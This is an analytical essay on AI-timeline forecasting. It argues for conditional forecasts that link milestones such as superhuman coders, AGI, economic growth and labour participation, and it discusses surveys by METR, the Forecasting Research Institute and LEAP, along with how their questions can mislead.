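Toby Ord prefers to directly forecast what matters, even if the target is vague. *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the ground can see the cloud and plan for it, but once in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it. *Broad Timelines* suggests that AGI is likewise a useful idea from a distance but less useful close up.

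One commenter replied that Ord's own thresholds for dramatic change have the same problem, because they differ a lot from one another and each is vague. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over from humanity, and it is hard to tell whether someone who is out of work is permanently unemployable.

Ord accepted that the thresholds were vague and could be reached at different times, but saw no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. Ord mainly wanted to work out the deadline for work on AI risk, such as the date by which researchers must have solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A forecast of when AI could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs wouldn't supply that deadline, because someone would still have to forecast how the two dates are related. Forecasters would also get stuck on the last 1% of jobs, some of which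 people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Reserving them could delay the milestone for years without affecting the deadline.

Ord is right that the precise target leaves more work to do afterward, but forecasting the vague one involves that same work. To date "AI that could take over", a forecaster has to imagine what such a system could do, guess when those abilities will arrive and decide whether they would be enough. Because the date combines these judgments, if one forecaster gives 2038 and another 2045, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how capable it would have to be to take over.

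For Ord's own plans, leaving the link between milestones unstated may do little harm. *Broad Timelines* gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to write, publish and have an effect. Ord therefore thinks a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the real deadline came two years after Ord's threshold, the book would be too late only if the threshold arrived within three years. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to 100 years away, so the chance of that is 10%, and the book would keep 90% of its value. A two-year error in the link is unlikely to change an author's decision to write the book.

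Someone who publishes a forecast should usually state how the forecast for one milestone depends on the forecast for the other. A reader who accepts the forecast about remote jobs but not the one about danger can then keep the first and replace the second. If the forecast is a single date for a vague threshold, the reader can only accept or reject all of it.

### Asking people to suppose that a milestone has arrived

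A forecast can explicitly link milestones without fixing the interval between them. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power used for training. It then gives a median and an 80% range for the date of each later milestone. Readers who expect the coder in 2030 can't simply add three years to all the dates, because the forecast only covers a March 2027 arrival.

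In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried out conditional questions on eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. One outcome was a threefold acceleration of AI progress. More exactly, they asked for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then asked how the answer would change if AI passed various tests of research ability by 2027. These are the median answers without any supposition and with one of the most demanding ones:

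| What forecasters were told to suppose | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would settle most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

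The figures also show who would learn from such a result. Write $C$ for AI passing the test and $S$ for the acceleration. A consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

$$P(S) = P(S \mid C)\,P(C) + P(S \mid \text{not } C)\,(1 - P(C))$$

Take a superforecaster whose own answers match the two medians. The term $0.18 \times P(C)$ can't be more than the total of 0.08, so this person gives AI at most a 44% chance of passing. If it did pass, their forecast of acceleration would more than double. An expert with the median answers would hardly change their forecast, going from 20% to 20.5%. Either they already thought AI was almost certain to pass, or they didn't think the result would say much about acceleration. (Since these are medians, this is only a guide to how a typical member of each group might think.)

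Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A conditional question is therefore most useful when forecasters aren't already sure whether the condition will be met and think it would change their forecast.

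The survey also asked about four extreme events in society, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they still disagreed.

The two groups gave similar answers about how research ability leads to faster progress, but very different ones about how faster progress changes society. Their written explanations help explain the difference. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, and that AGI would cause huge changes in energy use. Superforecasters were divided about whether it would mean AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of physical barriers and human intervention. Using an expert's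 view of how faster progress affects society to interpret a superforecaster's forecast would therefore badly misrepresent the superforecaster.

With only 18 participants, the pilot can't establish much. On several questions their answers differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, so one more participant could have changed a median considerably. METR also saw signs that some people understood the definitions differently.

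### Outcomes under slow and rapid progress

LEAP asks conditional questions of a much larger group. Its forecasters imagine that by 2030 AI has progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly, and then predict what happens later. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table combines median expert forecasts from the survey of May and June 2026 on risks and the one of June and July on benefits, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports:

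| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |

The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts expect deaths to fall by about a third with slow progress and by four fifths with rapid progress. Some credited new treatments, but many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Several others thought AI might reduce poverty.

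These outcomes could not be converted by adding an interval to a date for AGI. Life expectancy has a level every year, and a health ministry wants to know that level in a year it has chosen. The answers also show whether a forecast of AI progress matters for a given outcome. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay at about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 in 2040 in every scenario, so anyone planning around that figure can ignore the argument about when AGI will arrive.

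Conditional forecasts also allow readers to use their own views about AI. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave these forecasts of average American economic growth in the five years to 2030:

| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

Multiplying each growth rate by the scenario's probability and adding the results gives

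$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

which matches the economists' median forecast without any supposition, 2.5%. (The match is a little lucky, since medians don't have to combine in this way.) A reader who accepts the economists' growth rates but gives the scenarios probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% gets about 3.0%. The reader has turned a forecast of AI progress into a forecast of growth without assuming that growth follows AI by a fixed number of years.

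The weak point is the assumption that the reader and the economists agree about what AI would do to the economy, when even the economists disagree with one another. Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% to disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. You would therefore learn very little about an economist's growth forecast from knowing when they expect powerful AI. This is partly because the economists expect fairly similar growth in all three scenarios, so moving probability from one to another hardly changes their forecasts.

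The ministry can use the same survey for employment. The median economist expected participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if AI progressed slowly and 55% if it progressed rapidly. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts for 2030 ranged widely, from about 53% to 64%, with a one in ten chance of a result beyond either end. That range includes the 2025 participation rate.

### Conditions on events and conditions on actions

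Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions because a probability alone is hard to act on. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a policy would make it more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how the expected path of AI would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

But a conditional probability isn't the same as a causal effect. If a government is more likely to restrict chip exports when it fears a war, then restrictions are evidence of that fear, and a forecaster who assumes the government has imposed them should also raise the probability of war. Their forecast of AI progress then includes the effects of war as well as those of the restrictions, so an official would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to export policy.

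LEAP's scenarios have the same limitation. Karger and colleagues warn, of their estimate of jobs lost to AI, that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slow ones in other ways too. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says its risk questions only partly identify the danger that rapid progress adds. Forecast deaths from the three diseases differ by 1.15 million a year between scenarios, but speeding up AI wouldn't necessarily prevent that many deaths, because a peaceful and prosperous world might both make faster progress in AI and spend more on clinics.

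A health ministry that sees AI progressing rapidly in 2030 and wants to know what to expect should use the ordinary conditional forecast, which includes everything that tends to accompany rapid progress. A government deciding whether to speed AI up needs a causal forecast. Karger and colleagues asked for causal forecasts of policies, telling participants to judge each proposal in isolation and ignore the political conditions under which a government might adopt it. Economists thought that retraining displaced workers would raise labor force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point.

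Conditional forecasts can also help people decide in advance when to change their plans. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set triggers for reassessment. If AI systems came to do more than half of AI research, for example, planners would have to revise assumptions that depend on AI arriving late. An agency that already had a conditional forecast for that event would also know roughly how far to revise its dates.

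### What conditional forecasts cost

The number of conditional questions grows quickly with the number of milestones. A forecaster could suppose that any one of $n$ milestones has arrived and then forecast any of the others, which gives $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, or 30 for six milestones. Asking about three possible dates for each milestone in a pair gives nine combinations per pair, or 270 questions in total. Supposing that two milestones have arrived would add more questions.

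Few people would answer all the questions. The survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average, and 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it, though they offered $100 an hour.

If the milestones came in a known order, and the wait for each depended only on when the previous one arrived, five links between consecutive milestones would be enough to connect all six. That is a strong assumption, because whatever made an early milestone arrive quickly may also speed up the later ones. Filtering the runs of a simulation, as the AI Futures Project did in November, gives conditional forecasts for every pair with almost no extra work, but these forecasts are only as good as the simulation.

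Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If the superhuman coder in AI 2027's forecast doesn't arrive in March 2027, nobody will find out whether the dates for what follows were accurate. Only one of LEAP's three scenarios can be the best match for 2030, so nobody will be able to directly test the forecasts for the other two. A forecaster could answer carelessly about an unlikely scenario and probably never be found out.

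Researchers can still check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. Some economists gave the rapid scenario such a high probability, and such a wide range of results, that their overall forecast was too narrow to be consistent with it. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the distributions that Karger and colleagues fitted to economists' answers were inconsistent in this way. Some of the inconsistency may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists. Forecasts that pass the check can also be inaccurate.

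Question wording can also cause forecasts to be misreported. When the institute launched LEAP, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Critics pointed out that a share of the panel isn't a probability. The institute corrected the text, and *Introducing LEAP* now describes the figures as expected shares of the panel.

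To see the difference, imagine a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The share they should expect to choose "rapid" is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

so the honest answer to the survey is 26%, not 20%. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer. And it's hard to know how many panellists noticed what the question was asking, given that the institute itself described it wrongly.

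A second complaint was that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to pick one of the three scenarios. One of the report's researchers replied that asking for the best match was meant to cover slower futures too. People who expect less progress can therefore choose "slow", but two people who choose it may be imagining quite different worlds.

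AI's uneven abilities make the scenarios even harder to apply, because each one combines research, programming, creative work and robotics. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem seems to fit the rapid scenario, while household robots may barely match the slow one. Two economists who both assume "rapid progress" could disagree about growth because only one is imagining good robots. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences could explain some of the disagreement they attribute to economics. They think the effect is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

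Confusing votes with probabilities distorts how likely each scenario seems, but readers can replace those figures with their own. An unclear scenario is the more serious of the two problems because it affects the conditional forecasts themselves. A narrower scenario, such as AI beating researchers at month-long projects, is less prone to this, but the forecast then covers fewer of the ways AI might change the economy.

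### What a forecaster could publish

These drawbacks are a reason to choose conditional questions carefully. A forecaster could start with a separate probability distribution for each target that readers care about, and state the assumptions behind each one. LEAP's dates for AGI, for instance, assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Stein-Perlman suggests stating whether a forecast assumes no catastrophe happens first, and whether it predicts when something becomes feasible or when it happens. It also helps if forecasters say whether they are giving their own impression or have adjusted it towards other people's opinions.

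Next come conditional forecasts for the few links that affect a decision. The ministry might receive something like this (the figures are invented):

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives by the end of 2032 | 40% |
| Labour force participation falls below 58% by the end of 2040 | 40% |
| Participation falls that far, if Top-Expert-Dominating AI has arrived by the end of 2032 | 70% |
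| Participation falls that far, if it hasn't | 20% |

The figures are consistent, since $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. They are also more useful than the second row alone, because at the end of 2032 the ministry will know which of the last two rows applies and can change its forecast to 70% or 20%. Until then it can prepare for both, perhaps by designing a larger retraining programme now and deciding later whether to pay for it.

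Readers who disagree can change one figure at a time. Someone who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI an 80% chance by the end of 2032, but accepts the last two rows, should put the chance of the fall in participation at 60%. Someone who accepts the 40% chance of the AI but thinks employers will be slow to use it might lower the 70% to 40%, which reduces the chance of the fall to 28%. Both can see where they differ from the forecaster, which they couldn't if the forecaster had published only two medians.

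The last row covers futures in which the AI arrives in January 2033 as well as those in which it never arrives, and employment could be very different in the two. If the ministry reached the end of 2032 with the AI apparently a month away, 20% would be much too low. Splitting the row into "arrives between 2033 and 2036" and "later or never" would fix most of this problem, but would require asking one more question.

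An interval is worth publishing only when it is narrow, and the forecaster should give it as a range. "An 80% chance that the second milestone follows the first within three to nine months" would be useful to a company planning its security. An average can be badly misleading, as in the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, where the average gap was zero. To check whether an interval is safe to publish, a forecaster can estimate it twice, first assuming that the first milestone comes in 2027 and then assuming that it comes in 2035. If the two estimates are far apart, the forecaster should publish both, each with its assumed arrival date.
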